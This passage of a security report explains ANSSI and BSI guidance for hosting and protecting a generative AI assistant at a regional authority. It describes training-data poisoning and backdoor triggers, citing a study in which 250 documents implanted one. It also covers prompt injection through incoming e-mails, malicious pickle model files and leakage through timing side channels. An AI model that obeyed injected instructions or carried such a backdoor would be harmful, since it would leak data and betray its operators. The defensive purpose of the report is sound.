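Separating the environments for each phase makes it harder for an attacker who gets into one to move to the next. It also reflects that different people usually work in each phase. An organisation that trains its own model pays for much of its infrastructure three times. One that uses a finished model without retraining it has no training environment to protect.

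For systems hosted on the internet, ANSSI's recommendation R13 calls for a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests so that users never connect to the AI system directly. One firewall should filter traffic from the internet, and another should filter it again before it reaches the system. The organisation should not use its internal staff directory for logins, since a break-in could then expose accounts that give access to its other systems. It should also avoid running the firewalls, reverse proxy and logging server on one hypervisor, because a single flaw could disable them all. The organisation therefore has to maintain additional machines and a second set of user accounts.

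The last of the five, recommendation R16, is to reserve GPUs for the AI system, because another application on the same chip might be able to read the sensitive data it processes. Several AI models may share a GPU if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. Where virtual machines use the GPUs, ANSSI wants dedicated hypervisors or a hardware filter that limits which GPU memory each machine can reach. Dedicated GPUs are expensive because they sit idle when the AI system has little to do.

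### Services open to the public

An organisation that offers a generative AI service to the public faces more attackers, and it can also lose its reputation if the service misbehaves in front of everyone. Recommendation R33 therefore adds several measures:

- train the model only on publicly available data;
- authenticate users before they can use the service;
- analyse every query, and check every answer before the user sees it;
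- keep users' queries and answers confidential;
- prepare for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a service with requests;
- secure the website through which users reach the system.

Training only on public data is the most effective confidentiality measure, since users cannot extract secrets the model never contained. Authentication lets operators trace and block abusive users, but people may not want to create an account just to ask about opening hours. BSI takes a similar approach. Alt and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, capping the computing power each request can use and temporarily blocking users whose inputs repeatedly trigger the filters.

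### What SecNumCloud requires

ANSSI defines a public cloud as hosting on the internet that several customers share. For organisations that choose one, recommendation R14 advises SecNumCloud in any of three cases: sensitive data, a critical effect on the business or untrusted users. R14 does not define "sensitive", "critical" or "trusted", though the list under R34 is a reasonable guide to what ANSSI considers sensitive.

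A provider that wants the qualification has to satisfy 1,200 control points, some technical and others concerning its nationality, ownership and governance. An assessment centre examines the service and reports to ANSSI, which decides whether to qualify that one service. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* explains that this certification company has replaced its own assessment framework with one that ANSSI published for all centres, which takes more audit time. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), for instance, grants a three-year qualification to a cloud from S3NS, a company of the French defence and technology group Thales, and states that the service offers protection from non-European law.

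That protection is meant to guard against laws such as the American CLOUD Act, which can oblige American companies to hand over data even if they store it in Europe. Strubel also mentioned the American FISA surveillance laws, China's intelligence law and the risk of a "kill switch", by which a foreign government uses export controls to cut off a digital service. He said that such powers had already been used against France. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, cites Microsoft's suspected suspension of e-mail services for the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in May 2025. Because the suspension is only suspected, it is weaker evidence than Strubel's general statement might suggest.

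Strubel rejected cloud companies' frequent reply that customers can encrypt their data, because a cloud must have the decryption key next to the data to process it, which gives the provider access to both. This applies directly to a language model, which has to work on the readable text of a query and any documents added to it. Confidential computing aims to shield data even during processing, but Strubel considered it neither reliable nor widely applicable enough to make trust in the provider unnecessary. SecNumCloud therefore relies on the provider to protect customers from everyone else and does not protect them from the provider itself, which is why it requires the provider to be European.

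The provider may still use foreign technology. S3NS runs Google software, and Strubel pointed out that every qualified cloud depends on some non-European operating systems, databases or virtualisation software. A European company has to run the service, and the technology supplier must not have access to the data or take part in daily operation. At S3NS, French teams have the source code and can inspect and test each update before they install it. Strubel acknowledged that reading code does not reveal every flaw. He added that S3NS examines Google's updates much more closely than French administrations and companies examine the Microsoft updates they install almost automatically on their computers.

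Qualification leaves two important risks. If the United States stopped supplying updates for a long time, the security of any cloud would decline quickly, and Strubel said that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off. Qualification also does not cover the behaviour of an AI model that a customer installs on the cloud service. According to Strubel, no method can yet give AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for conventional software.

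Strubel said that French operators of vital importance, whose failure would endanger the country, must use a SecNumCloud service for every critical system they run in the cloud. For their other systems, he advised them to identify sensitive data, avoid concentrating it and keep it out of environments subject to extraterritorial law.

### The French and German approaches to foreign providers

BSI shares the concern but deals with it differently. It uses the term "cyber dominance" for manufacturers' ability to keep permanent access to their customers' systems and data, according to a BSI announcement republished by Silicon Saxony (2026). On 27 April 2026, BSI published the Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A), which supplement C5, its minimum security criteria for any cloud service. The new criteria cover strategic, legal, data, operational, supply-chain and technological sovereignty,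 according to arc42's *C3A*. They are not binding. Customers choose the ones that suit their risks, and providers can use an audit to prove compliance.

Strubel argued that exposure to foreign law is a yes-or-no matter, so a provider could score well in a scheme that adds up points for many aspects of independence and still be fully exposed. He was criticising systems such as the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, describes as eight objectives with five levels of assurance. Strubel wanted to use such scores alongside certification, to measure how dependent a customer is.

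The European cloud association CISPE made a similar complaint about C3A, arguing that it does not protect against American law and cements dependence on the large technology companies, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*. The criticism is fair if a customer treats C3A as a general seal of quality. But a customer can also make the legal criteria mandatory and refuse any provider that fails them, which gives a yes-or-no answer as in France. ANSSI gives the assurance itself through a formal decision, while a C3A customer has to choose the right criteria and read the audit. Strubel thought the real difference was in how the two countries verify criteria rather than in the criteria.

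The German government has gone further and questioned the legal basis of the French method at European level. In a paper of 4 November 2025, it argued that EU cybersecurity certification may not include non-technical factors such as the influence of other countries, because public and national security are matters for the member states (reported in Tar and Bertuzzi, 2025, *Third-country influence in cloud certification scheme exceeds EU law, Germany says*). Less than two weeks later, ANSSI and BSI published their joint statement on cloud sovereignty, calling for stronger common standards. Strubel said in April 2026 that the planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act opened the debate on non-technical risks and that he wanted Europe to have that debate.

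BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, has also defended working with American providers. She called it unrealistic for Germany to do everything itself in the short term, but denied having said that digital sovereignty was unattainable, according to heise online's *Digital dependency*. She believes the state has to make it possible to use foreign products safely. Computer scientists who opposed BSI's cloud agreement with Google replied that such cooperation gives an American company a stamp of approval and disadvantages European competitors, heise online's *"Blackmailability" concerns* reported.

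In June 2026, the French and German governments agreed to define digital sovereignty as the capability and capacity "to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies" (*Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). They offer the paper as a framework that companies can use voluntarily to assess their own vulnerabilities.

### Do qualified clouds offer AI services and GPUs?

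By 2026, organisations could rent GPUs from providers with a SecNumCloud qualification, but ready-made language model services that ANSSI had qualified were harder to find. ANSSI's decision applies only to the services it names, so buyers need to compare it with the provider's advertising.

S3NS has the best-documented GPU offer. Its December 2025 qualification covers infrastructure, platform and container services (for running packaged applications), but the decision does not name any AI service or mention GPUs. *S3NS & Sovereignty*, by the American analyst firm Futurum, reports that the French quantum computing company Alice & Bob chose S3NS partly for the performance of its Nvidia H100 GPUs. Four of the company's roughly 15 internal services were already running there. Thales announced that Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, would come to S3NS from the third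 quarter of 2026. Futurum treated the delivery date and the availability of Google's Gemini models as open questions.

Cloud Temple, a French provider, advertises language models as a service on SecNumCloud-qualified infrastructure, as well as GPU instances. ANSSI (2025) qualified the company's infrastructure service and, in a separate decision, its OpenShift platform for running applications. Neither decision names a language model service. Cloud Temple told the same Assemblée nationale inquiry that its whole catalogue either has the qualification or is meant to obtain it, so a customer cannot assume that any particular product already has it. A model service on qualified infrastructure is still better protected than one on an ordinary cloud, but nobody has assessed the model service itself to the same standard.

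Numspot, another French company, sells a platform for language models, RAG and agents, and describes it as on the way to qualification. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini that will offer Microsoft services, expected approval in the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*. Bleu had not received approval by Strubel's hearing, where he called S3NS the only qualified offer of this mixed kind. ANSSI updates its catalogue of qualified services at least monthly. A customer should look up the service there, read the decision and ask the provider to confirm in writing that it covers the GPUs and any model service.

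German customers may get a similar offer from Thales and Google, which have built a German counterpart to S3NS with the same technology, according to IoT M2M Council's *Thales partners Google to secure cloud in Germany*. It was in preview and due for general release by the end of 2026, and the companies are designing it to meet C5 and C3A.

### Cost and choice of model

The most obvious objection to trusted hosting is its price. Strubel conceded that European alternatives will probably be more expensive and rarely perform as well. Small projects are affected most. Alice & Bob told Futurum that S3NS rents H100 GPUs only in groups of eight, which is expensive for small jobs. Recommendation R16 adds to the problem because the organisation cannot use idle GPUs for unrelated work.

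Strubel replies that the higher price is an investment. A customer who depends on one supplier has to accept that supplier's price increases, so the cheaper offer may not stay cheap. This argument is reasonable for a system that will run for ten years, but less convincing for a six-month trial. An organisation can keep a trial cheap by using only public documents, since it may then not need a qualified host. Public buyers may eventually get some help from procurement rules. The European Commission has proposed that bids on innovative cloud services and AI systems be scored partly on European added value, which would count for 15 of 120 points, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Technical quality and price would still decide most contracts.

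The other objection is that the strongest commercial models may be available only from their developers or on foreign clouds. An organisation can instead install a model whose parameters the developer has published on a qualified cloud or its own servers, though it must then assess the model's origin and install new versions itself. It can also look for a European supplier. In 2025 the French and German governments announced plans for a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral AI and the German software company SAP to provide AI for public administration (BMDS, *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE*, 2025). A third option is to keep sensitive documents in the trusted environment and send only public material to a stronger outside model. R34 allows this, but this approach relies on employees sorting each document correctly.

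### The choice for the regional authority

The regional authority can now test its assistant against ANSSI's three conditions:

| Condition in R14 | At the authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Personnel records, procurement files and residents' e-mails | Met |
| Critical effect | Staff could search files and write replies by hand for a few days | Probably not met at first |
| Untrusted users | 2,000 employees with their own accounts | Not met |

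The personnel records alone would justify a SecNumCloud host if the authority uses a public cloud. The second answer could change if the authority came to rely on the assistant to meet legal deadlines. The third answer is less reassuring than it looks because the condition does not cover hostile e-mails. People who e-mail the authority do not count as users, yet their text reaches the model.

Removing the personnel records would not change the outcome, because incoming e-mails contain names and addresses. An assistant that searched only the public notices and had no connection to the mail system would meet none of the conditions, so an ordinary cloud would be consistent with ANSSI's advice. If the authority then opened that assistant to residents, the assistant would have untrusted users, and ANSSI would again recommend SecNumCloud even though every document in the store was public. The measures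 in R33 would also apply.

For the full assistant, the supplier's terms matter as much as the host. If the outside company offers its model only through its own interface, the assistant will send that company passages from personnel files whenever a question calls for them, even if the document store is on a qualified host. The authority should therefore ask for a model it can install itself. It could then run the model and the document store together on qualified infrastructure with GPUs. It could also use its own servers, which ANSSI would accept and which would make sense if the authority already has a data centre and expects steady use.

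If employees reach the assistant over the internet, R13 also means that it should not log them in through the internal directory. The assistant must still limit each employee to the documents they may open, so the authority needs separate accounts with the same access rights and must update them whenever someone changes jobs. Otherwise an employee who has left the personnel department could still question the assistant about that department's files.

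A French authority would also have to follow the state's cloud circular. A German authority has no duty to use SecNumCloud, but it could ask providers for a C5 audit report and make the legal criteria in C3A a condition of the contract.

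## Protecting training data, models and components

Wherever the regional authority runs its assistant, it must also decide which documents to allow in the model's training data, because the model will be as sensitive as those documents.

Training slightly adjusts a model's parameters with each piece of text so that the model predicts the text better. The model does not store readable copies of documents, but some passages affect the parameters so strongly that the model can reproduce them, which ANSSI calls "regurgitation". Repetition makes this more likely, so Alt and colleagues advise developers to remove duplicates, but attackers can reconstruct even passages that appeared only once or a few times. They may also be able to find out whether a particular document was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the training data consisted of disciplinary files, learning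 that someone's file was included would itself reveal something about that person.

ANSSI and the BSI both plan for the worst case. ANSSI assumes that anyone who can use a trained model could access its training data. Alt and colleagues assume the same about everything the model can access while it operates, including documents that the system adds to a query. They also advise thinking carefully before sharing a model fine-tuned on sensitive data with third parties.

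Developers cannot attach access rights to a single training document because its influence is spread over many of the model's parameters. Each parameter also reflects many other documents, and every user's query passes through the same parameters. Developers could instruct the model not to discuss salaries with people outside the personnel department, but a cleverly worded query may get around the instruction. Alt and colleagues therefore advise against using written instructions to enforce access rights.

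Removing a document from a model after training is also difficult. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which adjust a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain content. In some cases, these methods only make it very hard to get the model to produce the content. The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the document.

### Who could read the personnel files

Suppose 12,000 of the authority's 400,000 documents are personnel files, which only 30 employees may read. If the authority fine-tunes a model on all its documents and makes it available to all 2,000 employees, it exposes the files to 1,970 people who have no right to see them. Most of them will never try to extract anything, and the model will not reproduce every file, but the authority cannot predict which passages the model will reproduce, or for whom.

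In recommendation R18, ANSSI strongly advises organisations to train a model only on data that its users may legitimately access. For an authority whose model has 2,000 users, this means documents that all 2,000 may read. The authority could fine-tune a separate model on personnel files for its 30 personnel officers, but it would have to protect that model as carefully as the files and could not offer it to anyone else.

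If the files stay in the document store instead, the authority can use role-based access control, which gives rights to roles such as "personnel officer" and then assigns people to those roles. The 30 officers can then ask about personnel files, while the other employees get answers only from documents they may open. This limit depends on several conditions:

- *The storage software must support access rights.* ANSSI points out that the options differ between tools. The vector database needs the same restrictions as the original files.
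- *The search must use the employee's rights.* If the assistant searches with its own account, which can open everything, the roles in the store protect nothing.
- *The check must come before the model reads the text.* Once a forbidden passage is in the prompt, only the model's instructions stand between the passage and the user.
- *Copies need protection too.* Logs and saved conversations may contain extracts from the files.
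- *The authority must control what it uses for later training.* If it fine-tunes the model on past conversations, the officers' questions and the answers they received will put personnel data into the model after all.

The last condition is easy to overlook because the leak may occur months after launch. In Recommendation R8, ANSSI covers it by asking the organisation to decide, before the project starts, when it will retrain the model and whether it will use business documents, user queries or the model's own answers.

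The authority might still want to train on personnel letters, for example to teach the assistant their style. It could remove names or create artificial letters based on the real ones. ANSSI accepts both methods but warns that attackers can combine anonymised data with other information to identify people. If only one employee in a small office is on parental leave, a letter about that leave could identify them even without their name.

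Alt and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. This makes training data harder to extract, but choosing the right amount of noise is difficult and takes significant resources. For style alone, the authority would do better to write a few sample letters by hand.

### Mapping the data and checking its origin

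Recommendation R7 calls for a map of all the datasets in each phase, including training data, test data, the document store and vector database, and users' queries and answers. If the model is proprietary, the map can also include its parameters. ANSSI says this data is complicated to protect because public, partner, internal and private data often end up in the same set, the volume can be very large, and the contents change whenever the organisation retrains the model.

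Alt and colleagues add that developers should record the source of each piece of data, any changes to it, and the model version it went into. If the authority later learns that someone tampered with a source, it can identify the affected model versions and withdraw them.

ANSSI advises organisations to map every software library and external module and assess how far to trust each one (recommendation R3). Recommendation R4 applies the same approach to outside data, including datasets for measuring performance. These are easy to forget, but a falsified test set could make a bad model look good. For assessing datasets, ANSSI refers to criteria from CNIL and to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes a standard way to describe a dataset. ANSSI does not define levels of trust, so each organisation needs its own scale.

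Alt and colleagues give more specific advice on collecting data safely, using "should" for measures they strongly advise and "can" for optional ones. Developers should assess the credibility of every source, use digitally signed data where possible and draw on many sources to limit the influence of any one attacker. They can also collect web pages at irregular intervals. An attacker who takes over a website may be able to keep false content online only briefly, and irregular collection makes the attack harder to time.

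A customer that buys a finished model cannot do any of this itself, but it can ask the supplier what data went into the model, whether the components came from trustworthy sources and how the supplier protected them. BSI includes these questions in its criteria for choosing a model.

### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even a small share is an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to control, so the danger seemed to decline as models grew. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

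The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

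The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. This experiment is closer to the authority's situation than the first, because the authority might fine-tune a model but will never train one from scratch. The authority could not rely on a large number of genuine letters to dilute a few malicious ones.

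The results have important limits:

- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, whereas BSI describes LLMs with up to a trillion.
- The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.
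- Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. More complex ones, such as making an agent carry out a malicious action, may need more examples.
- The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves. A real attacker would first have to get them into a developer's collection.

ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a report by the agency's threat centre, cites the result in the French conditional, which marks a claim as unconfirmed. It adds that ANSSI knew of no actual incident of this kind as of February 2026. The study appeared eight months after the Paris risk analysis, whose signatories judged that corrupting training data takes significant effort. That judgement now looks too reassuring about the amount of text an attacker needs, but it may still be right that placing the text and making the backdoor last are difficult.

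The figure of 250 does not apply to a document store, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Adding a document to a store leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model reads the retrieved passages each time it answers a question, so an attacker does not have to train it through repetition. One false passage about a filing deadline could be enough if the search finds it whenever someone asks about that deadline. The authority should not assume that 249 bad documents among its 400,000 would be harmless.

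However, the damage is easier to repair, because the authority can delete a false passage from the store within minutes, whereas removing a backdoor from a model may require retraining. The authority should therefore record each change to the documents, as well as control who may add or change them.

### Model files that can run code

Organisations often download models from public websites, and some model files can run a program on the computer that opens them. ANSSI describes this as a possible new form of supply-chain attack, in which a malicious model installs a backdoor on a user's computer as soon as they download it. ANSSI also mentions attackers who publish malicious packages under names that coding tools have invented.

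Model files saved in pickle, a standard Python format for storing objects, can run an attacker's code when they are loaded. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer carries them out in order as it loads the file. Some of these instructions can look up a Python function by name and call it. Programmers use this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run with the permissions of whoever opened the file, before anyone has used the model.

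A safetensors file has a much simpler structure. It starts with the name, type, dimensions and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software reads these descriptions and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot use it to start a program unless the loading software has a flaw.

In recommendation R6, ANSSI advises organisations to use secure formats such as safetensors and to forbid insecure ones such as pickle. Alt and colleagues are slightly less strict: they advise developers to avoid pickle where possible, and they suggest safetensors and MessagePack as alternatives. The French rule is easier for an administrator to enforce, since a download filter can reject the file type.

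A model saved in a safe format such as safetensors can still contain a backdoor, because poisoned training puts it in the model's weights and the format stores them unchanged. Some models also come with separate scripts, which need the same scrutiny as any other software from the internet.

### Keeping data and models unchanged

Once an organisation has chosen its data and model, it must be able to detect whether someone has altered them. ANSSI's recommendation R19 covers training data, and R20 covers the finished model and the scripts and programs the system needs. For training data, ANSSI suggests checking a digital signature or hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. ANSSI also wants regular checks on the model files. Alt and colleagues give similar advice and include the programs that prepare users' queries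 for the model, because an attacker could manipulate those too.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. If the supplier's model already contained a backdoor, it will still pass the check. The authority should also store the reference hashes separately from the model, or an intruder could replace both.

In recommendation R5, ANSSI extends this protection to software development through "DevSecOps", the practice of building security into every stage of development and operation. This includes least privilege for the tools that automatically assemble, test and release the software, secure storage of passwords and keys, and protection of the source code through code signing and multi-factor login. Automated tools should check both the source code and the running software. Recommendation R22 adds that administrators should release new versions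 from a separate administration system. These measures matter even to an organisation that buys its model, since it will probably write the code that connects the model to its own documents and mail.

ANSSI strongly advises against retraining a model directly in production (Recommendation R21). Some systems learn continuously from what users type, so any user could influence the model. ANSSI prefers retraining in the separate training environment, on selected and tested data, followed by the usual deployment steps. The organisation can do this at fixed intervals, such as every month, when performance falls below a threshold, or as needed.

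Some developers train a model on users' ratings of its answers. Alt and colleagues do not rule this out, but they warn that attackers could submit many false ratings to steer the model. They recommend having trained, trustworthy people rate the answers and suggest involving several independent reviewers. For the authority, R21 means that it may collect opinions through a "helpful" or "not helpful" button, but someone should check them before they influence the model.

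### Testing before release

In recommendation R23, ANSSI advises a security audit before the system goes into production. It lists four kinds of test:

- ordinary penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the web server, database and other conventional components;
- security tests of the organisation's own code;
- automated tests for weaknesses specific to AI models, such as adversarial attacks or the theft of the model;
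- manual tests by auditors, who try more sophisticated attacks.

R24 adds tests of answer quality, which the organisation can repeat regularly after launch to catch malfunctions early. Alt and colleagues want the tests to cover the whole system and all its interfaces, with particular attention to direct and indirect prompt injections. They advise testing regularly and whenever researchers discover a new vulnerability or attack method. Where the risks justify it, they recommend considering red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

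One of the most useful tests for the authority would be to place an invented personnel file, with a distinctive name and salary, in the store before launch. A tester with an ordinary employee's account would then try to obtain the salary by asking directly, requesting a summary or claiming to work in the personnel department. If the salary appears, the access rights are not working. The tester should repeat the test after every update to the search software.

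Testing is less reliable against backdoors, since a poisoned model behaves normally until an input contains its trigger. Alt and colleagues call this a significant challenge, and Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss backdoors. A supplier's good test results therefore can't replace information about where the model and its data came from.

### The G7 list of ingredients for AI systems

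When someone discovers a flaw in a software library, an organisation with a software bill of materials (SBOM) can quickly see whether it is affected. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies began adapting the idea to AI with BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed this with a list of minimum elements, which BSI and its Italian counterpart ACN led. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

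| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when, with which tool, and a digital signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, use of customers' data, intended area of application |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, known limitations, earlier models it builds on, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, content, sensitivity, hash, licence |
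| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a hardware inventory |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, operating figures such as uptime |

The elements supplement an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), since an AI system is also software. In July 2026, ANSSI and BSI joined other agencies in publishing *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a document from the American cybersecurity agency CISA that covers software in general. It replaces a 2021 list from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

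A buyer can use the G7 list to turn ANSSI's recommendations into requests to a supplier. The authority could ask for:

- the model's hash, so that it can check the file it receives (R20);
- the software libraries and outside services that the system uses (R3);
- the origin of each dataset and whether it contains personal or otherwise sensitive data (R4 and R7);
- the earlier model on which the supplier carried out fine-tuning;
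- whether the supplier uses customers' queries to improve the model;
- where the supplier publishes known vulnerabilities.

The authority could also add its own document store to the inventory, because the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group counts data that extends a model's context as a possible dataset.

Suppliers are not legally required to follow the elements, although these could help organisations meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note from the American law firm Morgan Lewis. A buyer that wants the information should therefore require it in the contract.

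Even a complete inventory may contain little information. An author without access to a model file should enter its hash as "unknown", so a reseller could deliver a correct document with many gaps. The signature proves who wrote the inventory and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the entries are true. A customer that uses the model only through the provider's interface also has no file to compare with the hash.

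The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that organisations also need to connect an inventory to vulnerability-scanning tools and security bulletins, or nobody will notice when a listed component becomes unsafe. The group considered including an element for how independently a system may act, which would help to estimate the damage from a successful attack. It left this out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety requirements. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) expects the list of elements to change as AI develops. For now, a buyer of an agent has to ask separately what the agent can do without human approval.

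## Filtering inputs and outputs, logging and handling failures

Tests before launch cannot find every weakness, and attackers keep finding new ways to word their attacks once a system is in use. ANSSI therefore recommends filters around the running model, detailed logs and a way to keep working without the AI if it fails. BSI's November 2025 paper on evasion attacks focuses on defences against manipulated text.

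### ANSSI's filters

In recommendation R25, ANSSI asks for four filters and one limit:

- a filter that stops malicious queries before they reach the model;
- a filter for queries that have no legitimate business purpose;
- a filter that keeps internal information about the model, such as its parameters, out of the answers;
- a filter that keeps sensitive information, such as private details or project references, out of the answers;
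- a maximum length for answers.

The business filter is probably the easiest to design, because an organisation knows its own tasks better than it knows its attackers. For example, the regional authority's assistant will never need to write code, so the authority can refuse all requests for code. This also blocks some attacks nobody has thought of yet.

ANSSI describes the filter for malicious queries as a check on what users send. If the authority installed this filter only where employees type their questions, a malicious e-mail would bypass it, because the system adds the e-mail to the query later. The authority therefore also needs to check the complete text immediately before it goes to the model.

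The filter for sensitive information has to take account of who is asking. If it blocked every salary, the 30 personnel officers could not use the assistant for their work, and if it removed every name and address, the assistant could not draft a reply to a resident. The filter works best on information with a fixed format, such as a bank account number. It would probably miss a sentence saying that someone earns a little more than her manager, so access rights in the document store must remain the main protection for the personnel files.

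A maximum answer length slows down anyone who tries to copy large amounts of text. With a limit of 2,000 characters, a user would need at least ten answers to copy a file of 20,000 characters, and each attempt would appear in the logs. The limit does not protect short pieces of sensitive information, such as a password or a diagnosis, because they fit into a single answer.

ANSSI also wants answers to consist of plain text without prediction scores, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. Models often give higher scores to text they saw in training, so the scores would make it easier to infer whether a given text was in the training data (membership inference). Some providers' interfaces return these scores to the customer's software, which should not pass them on to users.

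### Leaks through timing and size

Information can also leak through side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as the time a computer needs for a task or the electricity it uses. In recommendation R17, ANSSI advises organisations to prevent attackers from using side channels, for example to reconstruct an answer. Most side-channel attacks also threaten ordinary software, but some depend on how generative AI works.

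Many assistants send an answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it, so the user can start reading immediately. Encryption hides the words but can leave the size and timing of each piece visible. Someone who records the network traffic could compare this pattern with those of likely sentences and guess the subject or parts of the text.

ANSSI does not prescribe a particular protection. Developers can send several words at a time, or add meaningless data so that all pieces have the same size. An organisation that runs its own system can make these changes itself, while a customer of an outside service has to ask the provider. ANSSI considers the problem less urgent than hostile e-mail because the attacker must be able to observe the network. It becomes more important if employees use the assistant from home or while travelling.

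### BSI's paper on evasion attacks

BSI's advice is for organisations that operate a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to the announcement Paganini quotes. The regional authority would be one of them. Its staff can change the system around the model but not how the supplier trained it.

Attackers can vary their goal, technique, disguise, point of entry and target component. According to Deutscher Präventionstag, BSI focuses on countermeasures rather than individual attacks because so many combinations are possible.

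Hussain describes two broad groups of attacks in *BSI*, a summary on the website of the German IT provider ayedo. Coherent attacks use normal language to make the model depart from its assigned role, sometimes over several messages. Incoherent attacks use character strings that are meaningless to people but still influence the model. Attackers can also hide an instruction where people do not look, such as in a file's metadata. A filter can search for strange strings, but a coherent attack may look much like an ordinary request.

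Hussain arranges BSI's countermeasures in four levels:

| Level | Main countermeasures | Possible use at the authority |
|---|---|---|
| System and model | Filters before and after the model, structured prompts, additional training of the model | Check incoming e-mails as well as employees' questions |
| Data and execution | Isolated environments for processes, least privilege | Open attachments in an isolated environment |
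| External interaction | Secure design patterns, minimal action privileges | Let the assistant draft e-mails but not send them |
| Organisation and management | Labels and reasoning, procedures for incidents | Show the employee which documents a draft relies on |

BSI also suggests a baseline for organisations that do not know where to start. Hussain names three measures in it:

- *Structured prompts.* The software marks where the developer's instructions end and outside text begins, so that the model is less likely to confuse them.
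- *Labels and reasoning of data and action.* Hussain explains this as marking what the model has generated and making the basis of its decisions traceable. The full name suggests that the labels could also cover incoming data. The authority could mark every passage from an outside e-mail as untrusted.
- *Minimal action privileges.* The model can trigger only the actions that its task requires.

None of the three examples Hussain gives from BSI's baseline is a filter, though the baseline may contain more measures. ANSSI's R25 consists almost entirely of filters, and ANSSI limits automatic actions in other recommendations. An organisation that reads only R25 could therefore get a narrower idea of defence than one that starts from BSI's baseline.

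The accompanying checklist takes developers and IT security officers through the subject step by step and contains basic countermeasures. According to Deutscher Präventionstag, BSI made sure that existing tools or software libraries offer the measures in the paper. A small authority can therefore buy or install them instead of developing its own, although their availability does not show how many attacks they stop.

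BSI, quoted by The Decoder, warns that "currently there is no single bullet proof solution for mitigating evasion attacks". It expects the measures to make attacks harder or reduce the damage, but also expects attacks to develop as quickly as the models do. Authorities will therefore need to return to the checklist after completing it. BSI also tells organisations to do their own research and use it in their risk analysis.

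### How well the defences hold up

Older security problems help explain why BSI is so cautious. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved space for, and the excess can change what the program does. Antivirus software can search incoming data for known attack code, but CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, considers this less effective than using a programming language that prevents buffer overflows.

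A safer programming language can prevent buffer overflows, but there is no known equivalent for prompt injection, because an LLM does not separate instructions from other text. Computer Weekly's *Prompt Injection untergräbt die Kontrolle über Sprachmodelle* explains that no reliable patch exists because the attack uses one of the model's basic functions, following instructions in ordinary language. Structured prompts make the boundary between instructions and other text clearer, but the model can still ignore it. Filtering, a second-best solution for buffer overflows, is therefore one of the main defences against prompt injection.

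Recent models resist some attacks much better than others. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports that this OpenAI model, released in September 2026, resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model. It failed in 8.5% of tests with indirect injections, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

At these failure rates, if the authority received 20 e-mails with hidden instructions a day and had no other defence, one or two attacks a day would succeed against Astra and about one against Opus 5. With 20 direct attacks a day, Astra would fail about once in 500 days. The figures are second-hand, and a customer would need to know the test method before relying on them. Real attackers can also adapt their wording to a particular system. Still, the gap between the two kinds of attack is large enough to suggest that the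 authority should worry more about its incoming mail than about its employees' questions.

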